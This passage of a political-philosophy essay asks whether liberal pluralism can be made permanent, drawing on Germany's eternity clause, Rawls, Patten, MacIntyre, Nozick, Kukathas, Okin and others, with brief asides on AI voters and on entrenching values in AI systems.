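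Neither answer fully supports the critic's argument. If Suber is right, rules stay fixed only as long as people accept them. Ross's deeper norm is permanent but not liberal, since it would let a parliament appoint a dictator as its successor. To protect pluralism, a constitution must fix something with more content than Ross's norm.

After the Second World War, Germany tried to make some constitutional principles unchangeable. The constitution of 1919 had allowed amendments by two-thirds majorities, and in March 1933 parliament passed the Enabling Act by such a majority, with the Communist deputies under arrest or in hiding and stormtroopers intimidating the rest. The Basic Law, the constitution since 1949, still allows amendments by two-thirds of both chambers. But Article 79(3), known as the eternity clause, forbids certain amendments however large the majority. It protects the principles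 of Article 1, which concern human dignity and human rights, and those of Article 20, which include democracy and the rule of law. It also protects the division of the country into federal states and their part in making laws. Europeans for the Planet's *the achievements of enlightenment* (2025), a blog essay, presents the clause as lasting protection for the liberal values behind the basic rights in Articles 1 to 19. But its direct protection is narrower, since parliament may amend the articles on speech or assembly if it respects the principles in Articles 1 and 20.

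Article 79(3) of Germany's Basic Law is not on its own list of protected provisions. On a literal reading, a two-thirds majority could repeal the clause and then abolish democracy. German lawyers generally reject that reading because it would make the clause pointless, but their view protects democracy only if judges share it and governments obey the judges. The Basic Law can also be replaced. Under Article 146, it ceases to apply once a constitution freely adopted by the German people comes into force, and lawyers disagree about whether the new constitution would have to respect the principles that Article 79(3) protects.

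One of the best-known unchangeable rules in democratic law may therefore bind parliament without binding the people. It has lasted 77 years in one country, but no German majority has tried to abolish democracy in that time, so its record cannot show whether it would stop one that did.

### Peace without shared rules

Some pluralists hope to do without protective rules. In *Two Faces of Liberalism* (2000), the British political philosopher John Gray distinguishes liberals who hope people will eventually agree on the best way of life from those who only want different ways of life to coexist in peace. He prefers peaceful coexistence, which he calls modus vivendi. The parties need not share a reason for keeping the peace, and each may keep it only because it would lose too much by fighting. Rawls used the same term for an arrangement he thought inadequate, because such a truce lasts only as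 long as the balance of power behind it.

History gives some support to Rawls, since some balances between rivals have given way to empire or common rules. The balance among the Warring States ended in conquest. A commenter on *multilateral lock in*, an EA Forum essay about rivalry between several powers, points out that Europe's wars eventually gave way to cooperation within the European Union, and concludes that competitive arrangements usually turn into something else.

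In space, pluralism might last without any rule to protect it. If star systems are much easier to defend than to attack, powers with opposed values could coexist for millions of years without agreeing on anything. The critic's first premise is therefore false as a general claim.

But this kind of variety would not satisfy most liberals. Each power could ban dissent at home, and a person born under one that did would have no way out. A balance of power protects those who can defend themselves, but an individual dissenter usually can't defend herself against her own government. Gray expects every regime to meet some minimum standards of decency, although he denies that they are specifically liberal. The first premise therefore holds for the pluralism that Goldstein and Salib want, in which people compete, persuade and vote within a society as well as between societies.

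### How much entrenchment is enough

A constitution can make its central rules hard to change but not unchangeable, for instance by requiring a supermajority, a referendum or a second vote after an election. No Set Gauge argues for something like this, warning that inviolable rights are "a type of lock-in too" and that societies sometimes need carefully guarded ways to alter their foundations. It credits British institutions of the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries with both protecting liberty and adapting when they had to. The drawback is that a large enough majority can still end pluralism, as the German parliament did in 1933.

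How much that matters depends on whether the contest can start again. Suppose an open society has a probability *c* of closing in each generation, and a closed society has a probability *r* of reopening. In the long run, the society will be open *r*/(*r* + *c*) of the time. The table compares ordinary rules, which fail in 5% of generations, with entrenched rules, which fail in 0.5%. These numbers are illustrative.

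| | Closed regimes fall often (*r* = 20%) | Closed regimes almost never fall (*r* = 0.1%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rules (*c* = 5%) | Open 80% of the time | Open 2% of the time |
| Entrenched rules (*c* = 0.5%) | Open 98% of the time | Open 17% of the time |

If closed regimes often fall, ordinary rules keep a society open most of the time, and pluralism can last without rules that are very hard to change. If AI makes closed regimes nearly permanent, even strong entrenchment leaves the society closed for most of its history unless it makes the risk of closure extremely small. The second premise is therefore much more plausible for the future MacAskill fears than for the past. Because only the ratio of *r* to *c* matters in the formula, making closed regimes ten times more likely to fall would do as much good, by this measure, as making liberal rules ten times less likely to fail. Liberals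 could therefore shift some effort from making a liberal regime permanent to preventing permanent closed ones.

Goldstein and Salib's discussion of AI voters shows how graded entrenchment can become absolute. They regard a flood of votes from easily copied AIs as a variation on the tyranny of the majority, and they take two kinds of remedy from American practice, giving minorities extra weight, as the Senate does, and putting some decisions beyond ordinary lawmaking, as the Bill of Rights does. They suggest that AIs built to do a particular person's bidding might get no vote, because their votes would duplicate that person's. For AIs with preferences of their own, possible rules include capping their votes, randomly varying their ideologies, and installing liberal values in them. Goldstein and Salib do not choose among these options, but they would entrench many of them in the constitution.

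The paper draws on the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock to argue that all parties should want such rules if manipulating the vote is expensive, nobody knows who would win, and the struggle could destroy what democracy provides. These conditions would often hold, but not for a party that was sure it could build the most voters or one that cared little about what democracy provides.

Installing values is the most troubling option. Suppose that an amendment needs two-thirds of the vote, that AIs hold 40% of it, and that every AI has a built-in commitment never to weaken the liberal constitution. No amendment to weaken it could pass, even if every human voted for it, although the constitution would still contain a procedure for changing its central rules. A cap on the AIs' share of the vote could prevent this if it kept them below the third needed to block an amendment.

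The details of the values installed in AIs also matter. An AI that accepts electoral defeat and doesn't use force can still vote for almost any constitution, whereas one that must prefer a liberal constitution cannot. Randomly varying the values across AIs would leave the outcome more open, though somebody would have to choose the range of ideologies to draw from.

### Who enforces the rules

Even well-designed rules need an enforcer. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, Hanson argues that central powers strong enough to limit competition between nations could themselves make values permanent, a danger he thinks MacAskill overlooks. To stop a country from growing too large, for example, an international body would need the power to overrule it. If the body could overrule every country, it could also protect its own values from all of them. Hanson suspects that many people want to regulate the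 competition because they think they already know the best values and fear those values would lose. He does not count MacAskill among them, since MacAskill doubts that today's popular values are the best.

No Set Gauge identifies the same tension within liberalism. Individual rights need some central power to enforce them, but everyone who wants power will try to capture it. The essay describes good institutions as ways of easing this tension. Democracy, for instance, lets people give a government considerable power while still being able to dismiss it.

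The natural liberal reply to Hanson is to have many guardians. Goldstein and Salib, for example, rely on divided power to prevent dominance. They also cite research that describes democracy as a "meta-institution", a set of procedures for changing other institutions, including its own voting systems. Schliesser also looks to institutions to sustain a plurality of values, and adds that this does not require permanent war.

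Several guardians are much safer than one only if they fail independently. Suppose a society has five, each with a 10% chance per generation of falling under the control of someone who wants to end the contest. If their failures are independent, the chance of losing all five in the same generation is one in 100,000. If there is also a 1% chance of a war, an economic collapse or a hugely popular leader that would bring down all five together, the total risk rises to about 1%, a thousand times higher. Courts, police forces and armies that all depended on copies of the same AI system could fail together in the same way.

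Dividing power answers Hanson's worry about a single guardian that freezes its own values, but it makes reform harder, because guardians who can block a bad change can usually block a good one too. If voters can replace all the guardians over several elections, they can eventually choose ones who will dismantle the liberal order. Any guardians the voters can't replace could freeze their own values, as Hanson feared.

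## Whether the rules can be neutral between ways of life

According to the third premise, the rules that keep the contest between values going express disputed liberal values. Many liberals would deny this because they think a state can protect the contest without taking a side, much as a state with no official church can protect every religion. The philosopher Richard Arneson rejects this idea, which he describes in *Liberal neutrality on the good* (2003) as religious toleration extended to all questions about what makes a life worth living.

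### Four kinds of neutrality

Neutrality means not favouring one conception of the good over another, but a policy can favour a conception in several ways. The political theorist Alan Patten distinguishes four kinds of neutrality in *Liberal Neutrality* (2012). He considers legislators who establish the majority's church only because they expect an official church to have good social consequences, such as peace. They have no opinion on whether the religion is true. The table compares their policy with a law that gives everyone the same freedom of religion.

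| Kind of neutrality | What breaches it | A state church adopted only for social peace | Equal freedom of religion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aim | Trying to make some conception of the good more or less successful | Passes, because the aim is peace | Passes |
| Justification | Relying on a judgement about how good some way of life is | Passes, because the legislators take no view of the creed | Depends on the reason for the law |
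| Effects | Helping some conceptions more than others, with nothing to offset it | Fails if the church gains at its rivals' expense | Fails, because some creeds lose members once people can leave |
| Treatment | Accommodating some conceptions more than others | Fails, because only one church gets the privilege | Passes |

Patten concludes that neutrality of aim and neutrality of justification permit too much, because both can allow an established church, which is a plain case of official favouritism. Neutrality of effects rules out almost everything. Even basic freedoms affect ways of life unequally, since dull and unpopular ones lose more members when people are free to leave.

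Patten prefers neutrality of treatment, which depends on what the state does for each way of life, not on how well each one fares. Suppose a council opens its field to any team sport in a town with hundreds of softball players and five people who like cricket. There will be plenty of softball and no cricket, but the council has treated both groups alike. Taxing the goods that one way of life needs at 25% and those its rival needs at 15% is unequal treatment, even if the taxes don't change anyone's habits.

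A government can treat people equally for a partisan reason. If it subsidised every religion equally because the scripture it followed commanded this, citizens who rejected that scripture could fairly complain that the state was acting on somebody else's creed. Similarly, a critic of open-ended pluralism can grant that liberal rules apply to everyone alike and still ask whether the reasons for having them favour some ways of life.

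### Rawls and the original position

In *Political Liberalism* (1993), John Rawls gives up on making the rules neutral in their effects. He accepts that any just constitution will influence which doctrines keep their followers, and he thinks it futile to try to counteract that influence. A religion that could survive only by controlling the state and suppressing its rivals would disappear from the society he recommends. Following Isaiah Berlin, the British historian of ideas, he holds that there is "no social world without loss". No society has room for every way of life, and some that die out may have had real worth. Rawls doesn't think this loss makes a society unjust.

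The concession grants much of the critic's fourth premise, about exclusion, but Rawls resisted the third. His best-known argument for liberal principles uses the original position, an imaginary meeting where people choose principles for their society without knowing their own class, talents, religion or aims. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* explains that they choose from a list of the main conceptions of justice, picking the one that will best help them pursue their ends. Rawls argues that they would put equal basic liberties first. Because they don't know which way of life is their own, they can't rig the choice in its favour.

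In a 1973 review that Patten quotes, the philosopher Thomas Nagel objected that the setup is already individualist. It seems to assume that the best anyone can hope for is "the unimpeded pursuit of his own path", so long as he respects other people's rights. A woman might think that the best life is one in a village united by a single faith. In the original position, she has to choose rights, opportunities and income that would be useful whatever her aims turned out to be. These are less useful to her than to a solitary scholar, whom they serve very well, because she most needs her neighbours to share her faith, and no individual right can give her that.

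Rawls (1988), in *The Priority of Right and Ideas of the Good*, treats the charge of an arbitrary bias towards individualism as a misunderstanding. Liberal freedoms include freedom of association, so the woman can look for others who want the same life and settle with them. But she can't stop their children from leaving, and the life she values may depend on their staying. Nagel's objection therefore still holds in a limited form, because the original position allows for communal lives as options individuals may choose, and some communal lives are valuable to the people in them because they are not chosen.

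In *Moral Conflict and Political Legitimacy*, Nagel later defended liberal impartiality against a cruder version of his own complaint, the suspicion that it is "a sham" and that pleas for toleration disguise a campaign for secular and libertine morals. He answers that liberals offer a justification of religious toleration to the devout as well as to sceptics, and of sexual toleration to people who think extramarital sex is sinful. A rule can have wide appeal even if it comes from a partisan source. But in *Rawls and Liberalism*, he traces the liberal tradition back to "the moral sovereignty of each individual", an idea he finds in Locke and Kant and that many devout people would reject.

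In his later work, Rawls tried to justify basic political principles without relying on disputed moral and religious doctrines. The political philosopher Michael Sandel doubted that this could be done consistently. His review of Rawls's book *Political Liberalism*, published under the same title (Sandel 1994), discusses Stephen Douglas, the American senator who wanted the country to set aside the morality of slavery and let each territory decide for itself. Sandel asks how Rawls could oppose slavery without relying on the kind of moral view he wants to set aside. Rawls could appeal to the equality of citizens as a shared political value, but Americans in Douglas's day did not share it. Someone who condemns slavery even where the local political culture accepts it is making a moral claim that is not neutral.

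### Liberalism as one tradition among others

*After Virtue's Critique of Liberalism* (Rondel 2024) reconstructs a broader charge by the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre. MacIntyre argues that liberals see a person as someone with preferences who can step back from any role and choose another. On this view, if no preference is objectively better than another, a government should not rank them. Politics is then about fair procedures, and markets look attractive because they respond to people's preferences without ranking them. MacIntyre thinks this picture of people is wrong because everyone starts life as somebody's son or daughter, in a particular city and nation, with debts and obligations they never chose.

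MacIntyre adds that liberalism has "its own broad conception of the good" and restricts rival conceptions in public life. He identifies this good with "the continued sustenance of the liberal social and political order". Rondel points out that this implies a liberal order would last permanently in the best of all possible worlds.

The description fits Goldstein and Salib unusually well, since they want to keep markets and democracy forever. Their preference-based measure of welfare is neutral between a taste for opera and a taste for football, but not between either taste and the belief that a good life consists in obeying God, regardless of what one wants. Goldstein and Salib defend institutions by their results, which requires a standard for good results, and MacIntyre's tradition rejects theirs.

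MacIntyre also thought that liberals win arguments by absorbing them into debates among liberals. In a passage quoted in First Things' *The Achievement of Alasdair MacIntyre*, he complains that modern politics consists almost entirely of debates between "conservative liberals, liberal liberals, and radical liberals". If he is right, an endless contest under liberal rules would be much narrower than it appears. But parties that openly reject liberalism have won elections in several democracies, so the absorption is at best incomplete.

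The British philosopher Bernard Williams replied to MacIntyre in the London Review of Books. He argues that even if liberalism is a tradition that has misunderstood itself, the same is true, by MacIntyre's own account, of all the other traditions he discusses. MacIntyre thinks those traditions can learn from one another, so liberalism should get the same chance. Williams adds that even if impartiality is a fantasy, it may help people from different traditions talk to each other better than open partiality would. He does not refute the third premise, but denies only that having contested values makes a tradition worse than its rivals.

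MacIntyre opposed liberal philosophy but supported some liberal institutions. According to an essay in Public Discourse, he called the neutrality of the state "an important fiction", worth keeping because no modern state can be trusted to promote values. He supported the separation of church and state and American-style free speech so that people could continue to inquire together into the human good. An opponent of liberalism can therefore accept much of what liberal rules require for his own reasons, which makes the rules less sectarian than the third premise suggests. But MacIntyre's reason is also contested, because a community that considers it a sin to question its founding truths has no reason to want rules that protect such inquiry.

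The Canadian philosopher Charles Taylor, in *The Politics of Recognition* (1992), readily gives up the claim that liberalism is neutral. He was writing after Iran's leader had called for the killing of the novelist Salman Rushdie over *The Satanic Verses*. Some liberals hoped to offer people of all cultures a neutral meeting ground by keeping religion out of politics. Taylor replies that mainstream Islam does not separate the two as Western liberals expect, and that the separation grew out of Christianity. In his view, liberalism expresses one range of cultures and is incompatible with others. He calls it "also a fighting creed" that has to draw a line, and he draws one at incitement to assassination. He sees no contradiction in this, because he thinks politics cannot avoid substantive distinctions of this kind.

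Taylor also shows that liberals disagree about which rules to fix. One kind of liberal society, which he associates with the American philosopher Ronald Dworkin, commits to fair procedures and adopts no public view of the good life. Another kind, which he finds in Quebec and prefers, may pursue a collective goal such as the survival of French, provided it protects minorities and fundamental rights. Taylor would have fundamental rights "unassailably entrenched" and leave lesser ones open to revision. A constitution that entrenched Dworkin's version would rule out Quebec's, so fixing liberal rules forever could settle a dispute among liberals as well as one between liberals and their opponents.

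### Whether neutral laws teach a view of the good

A group of mostly Catholic writers known as postliberals go further than MacIntyre. One of them, the Harvard law professor Adrian Vermeule, calls postliberalism a "negative category" whose members all reject liberalism's central premises, according to RealClearReligion's *Integralism by Another Name* (2025). Vermeule and the political theorist Patrick Deneen argue that a liberal order cannot leave other ways of life alone. Deneen traces liberalism to the assumptions that people are separate individuals bound only by what they choose, and that they stand apart from nature and against it. He thinks a society built on these assumptions inevitably hollows out families, churches and communities. Vermeule writes that an inner necessity drives liberals to demand ever more conformity.

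Koppelman (2023) is a liberal law professor who has also defended the right of religious conservatives to live by their beliefs. His *It Is Tash Whom He Serves* objects that Deneen and Vermeule never explain how the supposed necessity works. He says Marx was wrong about capitalism but at least made his claim clear. Liberals usually defend freedom on grounds other than those Deneen attacks, such as that it lets different people live together in peace and limits the abuse of power. Many people in a free society also choose the sort of life that Deneen admires.

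Jacob Williams, a political theorist at Oxford, has since tried to supply the missing mechanism in a published debate, *Is Liberalism Inherently Authoritarian* (Koppelman, Williams and Pilkington, 2026). He imagines a country called Convivia, which repeals its laws on blasphemy, intoxication and sexual misconduct because they rest on Buddhist doctrine. Some of the reasons its politicians give are about neutrality, and others are about ending priestly power. Citizens are used to taking the law as a guide to right and wrong, so many conclude that what matters in life is choosing freely, whatever one chooses. Two or three generations later, people who have known nothing else feel that moral criticism of someone's choices injures that person, and they begin to support laws against it.

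Koppelman doubts that many people value free choice above all else, as Jacob Williams says they do, since most liberal parents would be heartbroken if a child chose to spend life in a drugged stupor. He adds that, by Jacob Williams's reasoning, a legal right to choose one's religion should have made Americans indifferent to religion, but for a long time it did not. He also sees no reason why people who did value free choice above all else would want to coerce those who disagree. Jacob Williams answers that strict religious neutrality in America dates only from the 1940s, and that by 2010 most religious Americans believed other faiths offered equally valid paths to salvation, whatever their own churches taught.

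The timing fits Jacob Williams's account but doesn't prove it. Legislators often repeal moral laws because voters have already stopped believing in them, in which case the change in belief causes the change in law. Koppelman also notes that the prosecutions and arrests for speech that alarm postliberals took place in Britain and Finland, and thinks them unlikely in the United States, which protects speech more strongly. That suggests a good rule on speech can block that last step even where the culture has changed. Williams acknowledges that nobody has done most of the research needed to test his mechanism.

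The third premise needs only the first half of the story, on which the two men are closer than they seem. Koppelman agrees that liberal regimes tend to socialise their citizens into distinctive habits of mutual respect. In a contest that lasts for thousands of years, all the contestants will therefore have grown up under its rules and will find some values easier to take seriously than others. Neutrality of aim does not prevent this, because it can happen without any official intending it.

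### Neutrality for a reason that is not neutral

Patten argues that neutrality can rest on a value that is not itself neutral. For example, the United States might stay neutral in a dispute between Denmark and Norway because it wants to remain friends with Sweden, which is staying neutral. Its reason is partisan, but it still treats Denmark and Norway alike. Patten calls this kind of neutrality "downstream", because it follows from some other value. "Upstream" neutrality would be a master principle that every other justification had to respect. Nagel's objection to the original position threatens upstream neutrality but not downstream neutrality, whose defenders don't claim a neutral starting point.

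The value that Patten starts from is a fair opportunity for self-determination. His argument has five steps:

1. People have an interest in self-determination, which means being able to pursue the conception of the good that they actually hold.
2. This interest matters because goods rarely improve the lives of people who see no value in them, and perhaps also because it is good in itself to live by one's own values.
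3. Everyone should have a fair opportunity for self-determination.
4. A state that accommodates some conceptions more than others denies some people that fair opportunity.
5. The state therefore has a weighty reason to treat conceptions equally, although other reasons can outweigh it.

Patten supports the fourth step with the example of a town that uses general tax revenue to build an expensive lacrosse stadium and plans nothing comparable for anyone else. Residents who don't care for lacrosse have less money for their own aims because the town has spent it on other people's. A special tax on lacrosse would be unfair in the same way, even if the revenue went to schools. Equal treatment matters even more for religion, sexuality, art and family, because people build their lives around them.

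A critic can find two contested values in the argument. The first is self-determination, which Patten says is not neutral. The second is his idea of fairness, because someone might think a fair state should help each way of life succeed equally well. Patten finds that implausible, since it would require the council to promote cricket until it was as popular as softball. But he admits that the case for neutral treatment depends on the wider view that justice concerns people's resources, not how well their aims turn out.

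Patten thus accepts most of the third premise and sees nothing embarrassing in it. On his argument, liberals can coherently say that their rules treat people alike while resting on a moral commitment. But they can no longer claim that people who reject the commitment are merely confused about what neutrality requires.

### Whether an illiberal claimant contradicts himself

According to Patten, the state owes no neutrality to conceptions of the good that are hostile to other people's self-determination. He thinks that anyone who objected would contradict himself, because he would be saying that the state must respect his own fair opportunity to live by his values, and must do so through policies that deny others the same opportunity.

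Suppose a preacher wants the government to force his neighbours into his church. When it refuses, he complains that it is being unfair to his way of life. Patten's reply works well against this complaint, because the preacher is relying on a principle of fair opportunity that his demand would violate.

Another preacher makes the same demand without appealing to fairness. He says that his doctrine is true, that his neighbours' souls are in danger and that the government ought to save them. His view may be false and cruel, but it is consistent, because he neither asks for neutral treatment nor wants it. Patten's reply applies only to people who demand neutrality for themselves, so a liberal has to answer this preacher's demand on its merits.

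Liberals often prefer not to say that the preacher's doctrine is false, and instead treat its truth as a question the state should not decide. According to another essay in Public Discourse, Sandel objects that a state which sets such doctrines aside has to deny that any of them might be true. That seems too strong, since a court that refuses to hear a confession extracted by torture does not declare the confession false. But the court needs a good reason to exclude evidence that might be true, and the state needs one to set aside a doctrine that might be true. If the preacher were right about hell, leaving his neighbours alone would let them suffer forever. Locke argued that force cannot produce the sincere faith that salvation requires, but that reply works only against preachers who agree that salvation requires sincere faith. To reject the other preachers' case for force, a liberal must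 think either that they are probably wrong or that freedom matters more than they allow.

Many illiberal groups ask for much less than the two preachers do. The elders of a closed community may want only to run their own affairs, without power over outsiders. They can appeal to self-determination without contradiction as long as the members want the life they lead. The difficulty begins with members who want to leave and children who have never known anything else, because their claims to self-determination compete with the elders' claim.

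### Whether value pluralism supports liberalism

Other liberals start from the claim that there are many real goods and no common scale on which to rank them. If so, no government can truthfully claim to know the single best way to live, and it seems to follow that it should let people choose. The American political theorist William Galston defends a version of this argument in *Liberal Pluralism* (2002). He concludes that there should be a strong presumption in favour of letting individuals and groups live by their own understanding of what gives life value, within the limits that a decent public order requires.

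Arneson, in *Value pluralism does not support liberalism* (2009), replies that no such presumption follows. Take the woman who must choose between a contemplative order and raising children. If neither life is better, a government that pushed her into motherhood would not be giving her a worse life than the one she wanted. To object, a liberal has to add that her choice matters, but value pluralism makes choice at most one good among many. The dispute therefore depends on whether restricting people needs more justification than leaving them free. Galston assumes that it does, which is itself a liberal assumption, and that the state lacks this justification when goods can't be ranked.

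The Australian political theorist George Crowder wrote in 1994 that value pluralism gives liberalism no support, but by *Liberalism and Value Pluralism* (2002) he had changed his mind. He now argues that people who must choose between conflicting goods without a formula have to think for themselves, so a society that takes plural goods seriously should develop its members' capacity to choose. He also argues that a society with room for many goods is better than one with room for few, and that liberal societies have the most room.

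John Gray uses the value of diversity to argue against liberals. Some goods, such as those of a settled hierarchy with shared rituals, may exist only in non-liberal societies, so if variety is valuable, the world should contain some of these societies too. This objection is especially awkward for anyone who wants liberal rules to cover everything humanity ever settles, because there would be no societies outside those rules to provide such goods, as there are when only some countries are liberal.

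The American philosopher Robert Talisse makes the more basic point that value pluralism describes what values are like, so without a further moral premise, nothing follows from it about what governments should do. A state that justified its rules by value pluralism would also take sides against hedonists and the many religious believers who rank one good above all others. It would fail the test of neutral justification more plainly than Patten's state does, because it would have an official theory of value.

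In his introduction to Berlin's *Concepts and Categories* (1978), Bernard Williams suggested that liberal societies express a truer understanding of the plurality of values than others do, and that people have reached this understanding through history. Now that they have seen how many different values can shape a human life, they would have to evade something they know to build a society around a single one. On this view, liberalism is the truthful response for people with that history, and the argument does not need to show that every possible society should be liberal.

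Bernard Williams's argument is more convincing than an attempt to deduce liberalism from the structure of value, but it gives less support to making liberal institutions permanent. People in ten thousand years will have more history to be truthful about, and nobody can say now that it will lead them to the same institutions. The argument therefore supports keeping a liberal society only for as long as it makes sense of what its members have learned.

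### Liberalism as a view of the good

The philosopher Joseph Raz rejects neutrality. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), he defends liberalism as a form of perfectionism, the view that the state may encourage good ways of living and discourage worthless ones. Raz thinks a good life in modern conditions is an autonomous one, which a person largely shapes for herself. Autonomy requires the mental abilities to form plans, freedom from coercion and manipulation, and an adequate range of worthwhile options. He thinks autonomy has value only when people use it to pursue something good, so a government need not protect bad options for the sake of choice. But he thinks it should rarely use force against choices that harm nobody, because coercion damages a person's autonomy as a whole.

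Patten accepts that autonomy needs an adequate range of options, but he thinks that large liberal societies offer thousands of options without special state support. He also argues that perfectionist policies are unfair to the people who don't respond to them. If the state subsidises opera to lure audiences away from musicals, some people will still prefer musicals. They will have paid for the opera, and their own shows may become more expensive or worse. Patten doesn't regard this unfairness as decisive, so a small subsidy that saved opera from extinction might be justified even though it was slightly unfair.

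Raz's position has the advantage of candour in answering the critic, because he would agree that liberal rules express a contested value. He would then argue that the value is real and that the critic has given no reason to abandon it. A theocrat also relies on a view of the good, so he can hardly complain that Raz does. They have to argue about whether autonomy is as valuable as Raz says, and they have no neutral way to settle that question.

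Raz's argument for autonomy also depends on the kind of society people live in. In modern societies, people choose their jobs, homes and spouses, and someone who cannot choose well will have trouble living well. He does not claim that people have never lived well in societies with little choice. His argument therefore gives a strong reason to protect choice in societies organised around it, but a much weaker reason to ensure that every future society is organised that way.

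## What happens to illiberal communities

Liberal states already contain communities that do not organise life around choice, and Raz's argument gives liberals little guidance about them. Philosophers most often use the example of the Amish, Christians who travel by horse and buggy and usually end their children's schooling at about fourteen. The first half of the fourth premise is that permanent liberal rules would exclude communities that reject liberal values. Whether this is true depends on what a community wants from outsiders and how it treats the people born into it.

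### Nozick's framework

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick proposed a "framework for utopia" in which anyone may found any kind of community, and nobody has to join one or stay in it. A central authority stops communities from invading one another, settles disputes that they can't settle peacefully, and enforces each person's right to leave. Within those limits, a community can ban books, regulate sex, or require members to pool all their income for as long as they live there. Nozick adds that although the framework is libertarian, perhaps none of the communities in it will be.

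Nozick distinguishes three kinds of utopian. Existential utopians want their kind of community to exist so that people who like it can live there. Missionary utopians hope to persuade everyone to adopt their way of life but won't force anyone. Imperialistic utopians are willing to use force. Rough examples would be a monastery, an evangelical church and a crusading army. Existential utopians can support Nozick's framework wholeheartedly. Missionaries can support it too, because they want converts who come freely, though they won't especially admire the variety it allows. Imperialists will oppose it as long as anyone disagrees with them, to which Nozick replies that "you can't satisfy everybody".

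Bader's *The framework for utopia* argues, against some critics, that Nozick outlawed only imperialistic behaviour, not imperialistic communities. A community of crusaders can live under its own law in its own territory, as long as it doesn't impose that law on its neighbours. Bader's reason is that people with different preferences about their own community can all get what they want by living in different ones, but preferences about how other people live can't all be satisfied. Two armies of crusaders can't both rule the same town, for example. A world that is best for everyone in it therefore has to leave out preferences about how other people live.

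An imperialist might reply that he never wanted a world that was best for everyone by their own standards. Bader accepts that any overarching order, including Nozick's, imposes its ideals on people who would prefer a different one. The fourth premise is therefore true of communities that want to rule others. This would not trouble Patten, who thinks the state owes no neutrality to conceptions hostile to other people's self-determination. It is also a weak argument for any rival system, because a world run by one group of imperialists would frustrate all the other groups.

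The framework works less well for people who never chose their community. Nozick admits that "If you don't like it here, don't join" is a better reply to a complaint than telling someone to leave. A woman who has spent most of her life in a village and has all her friends there may find a new restriction as hard to escape as a change in national law. Nozick suggests that people could insist, before joining, on a contract that compensates them if the community later changes its rules, and could use the money to move away.

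A child born in the village has not signed a contract. Nozick says that children must somehow learn about the range of alternatives in the world, but he recognizes that their elders may think it important to keep them from hearing about "a community of great sexual freedom" a hundred miles away. He also asks what people owe a community when they leave, for instance if it paid for their education on the understanding that they would use it there. He does not solve these problems.

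Nozick asks whether a permanently voluntary framework would be too rigid because it would rule out certain choices in advance, and says that it should indeed be "fixed as voluntary". He seems to accept this rigidity because it is so general and leaves room for so many kinds of life. He would even let an adult sell himself into slavery. If everybody gave up their freedom in this way, the framework would stop operating until their children came of age and could choose for themselves. So a community can bind consenting adults but never their descendants. A people who believe that membership comes by birth and lasts until death could not live by that belief under Nozick's rules, even if they had no wish to rule anyone else.

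### Autonomy and toleration

Liberals disagree about how far to intervene on behalf of people born into closed communities. Weinstock's *Value Pluralism, Autonomy and Toleration* distinguishes two camps. Autonomy liberals think a way of life has value for a person only if she has in some sense chosen it. She may choose strict obedience, but she must have been able to consider alternatives. Toleration liberals regard autonomy as one value among many. They think a life of deference to tradition can be just as good, even if the person living it never weighed it against anything else.

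The philosopher Will Kymlicka, an autonomy liberal, argues in *Multicultural Citizenship* (1995) that people need a secure culture because it supplies the options they choose from. He therefore supports "external protections", such as laws that stop outsiders from buying up an indigenous people's land. He opposes "internal restrictions", which a group uses to stop its own members from questioning or abandoning its customs. But he is wary of imposing liberal rules on national minorities by force, much as most liberals are wary of invading illiberal countries.

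William Galston belongs to the toleration camp, and Arneson criticised his presumption in favour of letting groups live as they see fit. Galston would let a group limit its members' freedom as long as they can leave. Weinstock lists Galston's four conditions for a meaningful right of exit: members must know that other ways of life exist, be able to assess them, be psychologically able to see them as real possibilities for themselves, and have the skills to take part in at least some of them.

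The political theorist Chandran Kukathas asks for much less. In *The Liberal Archipelago* (2003), he pictures a good society as a sea of islands with separate authorities, none of them responsible for making the others liberal. In a passage that Schliesser quotes, he writes that our basic interest "is not in being able to choose our ends" but in not being forced to serve ends we find repugnant. On this view, a woman who has kept her village's customs all her life without considering others has lost nothing essential if nobody has made her act against her conscience. Kukathas thinks freedom of association, including the freedom to leave, is enough. He accepts that some groups will use this freedom to treat their members, including children, harshly. But he thinks a state with the power to correct every group would be more dangerous, which is close to Hanson's worry about central guardians.

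The table compares how the four would treat some practices of illiberal groups.

| Practice | Nozick | Kukathas | Galston | Kymlicka |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruling outsiders by force | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Keeping an adult member by force | Forbidden unless she agreed to it in advance | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Strict rules for adults who stay | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed if they can really leave | Opposed if the rules suppress basic liberties |
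| Raising children to know no other life | Not allowed, though he has no settled remedy | Allowed | Not allowed | Opposed, though not always by force |

The four agree about would-be rulers but disagree most about children. A permanent liberal constitution would have to settle that disagreement. A sect that could live unchanged under Kukathas's version might have to change its schools under Galston's.

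### Whether a right to leave is enough

The political philosopher Susan Moller Okin thought that toleration liberals had overlooked the least powerful members of groups. In *Is Multiculturalism Bad for Women?* (1999), she argued that special rights for cultural groups can strengthen men's control over women. In a 2002 article on the right of exit, she argued that girls in patriarchal groups often get less schooling than boys, marry young and learn to think of themselves as subordinate, so the members with the strongest reasons to leave are often the least able to. Even a woman who could leave may have to give up her family, faith and friends to get the equal treatment that other citizens already have.

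Weinstock develops the objection into a dilemma. He imagines a community that teaches girls only to raise children and run a household, and treats any other ambition in a woman as a vice. If the state only forbids the community to keep members in by force, it abandons the girls. If it enforces all of Galston's conditions, it must require schooling designed to counteract much of what their parents teach. Weinstock thinks the lessons would have to present the community's view of women as false and weaken its psychological hold on the girls. A toleration liberal who required such schooling would be doing what autonomy liberals recommend.

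Weinstock probably overstates how much the state would have to do. A school can teach a girl bookkeeping, her legal rights and how people live in the nearest city without telling her that her mother is wrong. That would give her much of the knowledge and skills that Galston requires. It would do little for a girl who believes that women who leave go to hell, because she may be unable to treat leaving as a real possibility however much she knows about it. Kukathas could reply that her fear is part of her conscience and not the state's concern. Okin could answer that the elders taught her that fear to keep her from leaving. Both descriptions may be accurate, and a state that wants to respect consciences has no simple way to separate a belief from the upbringing that produced it.

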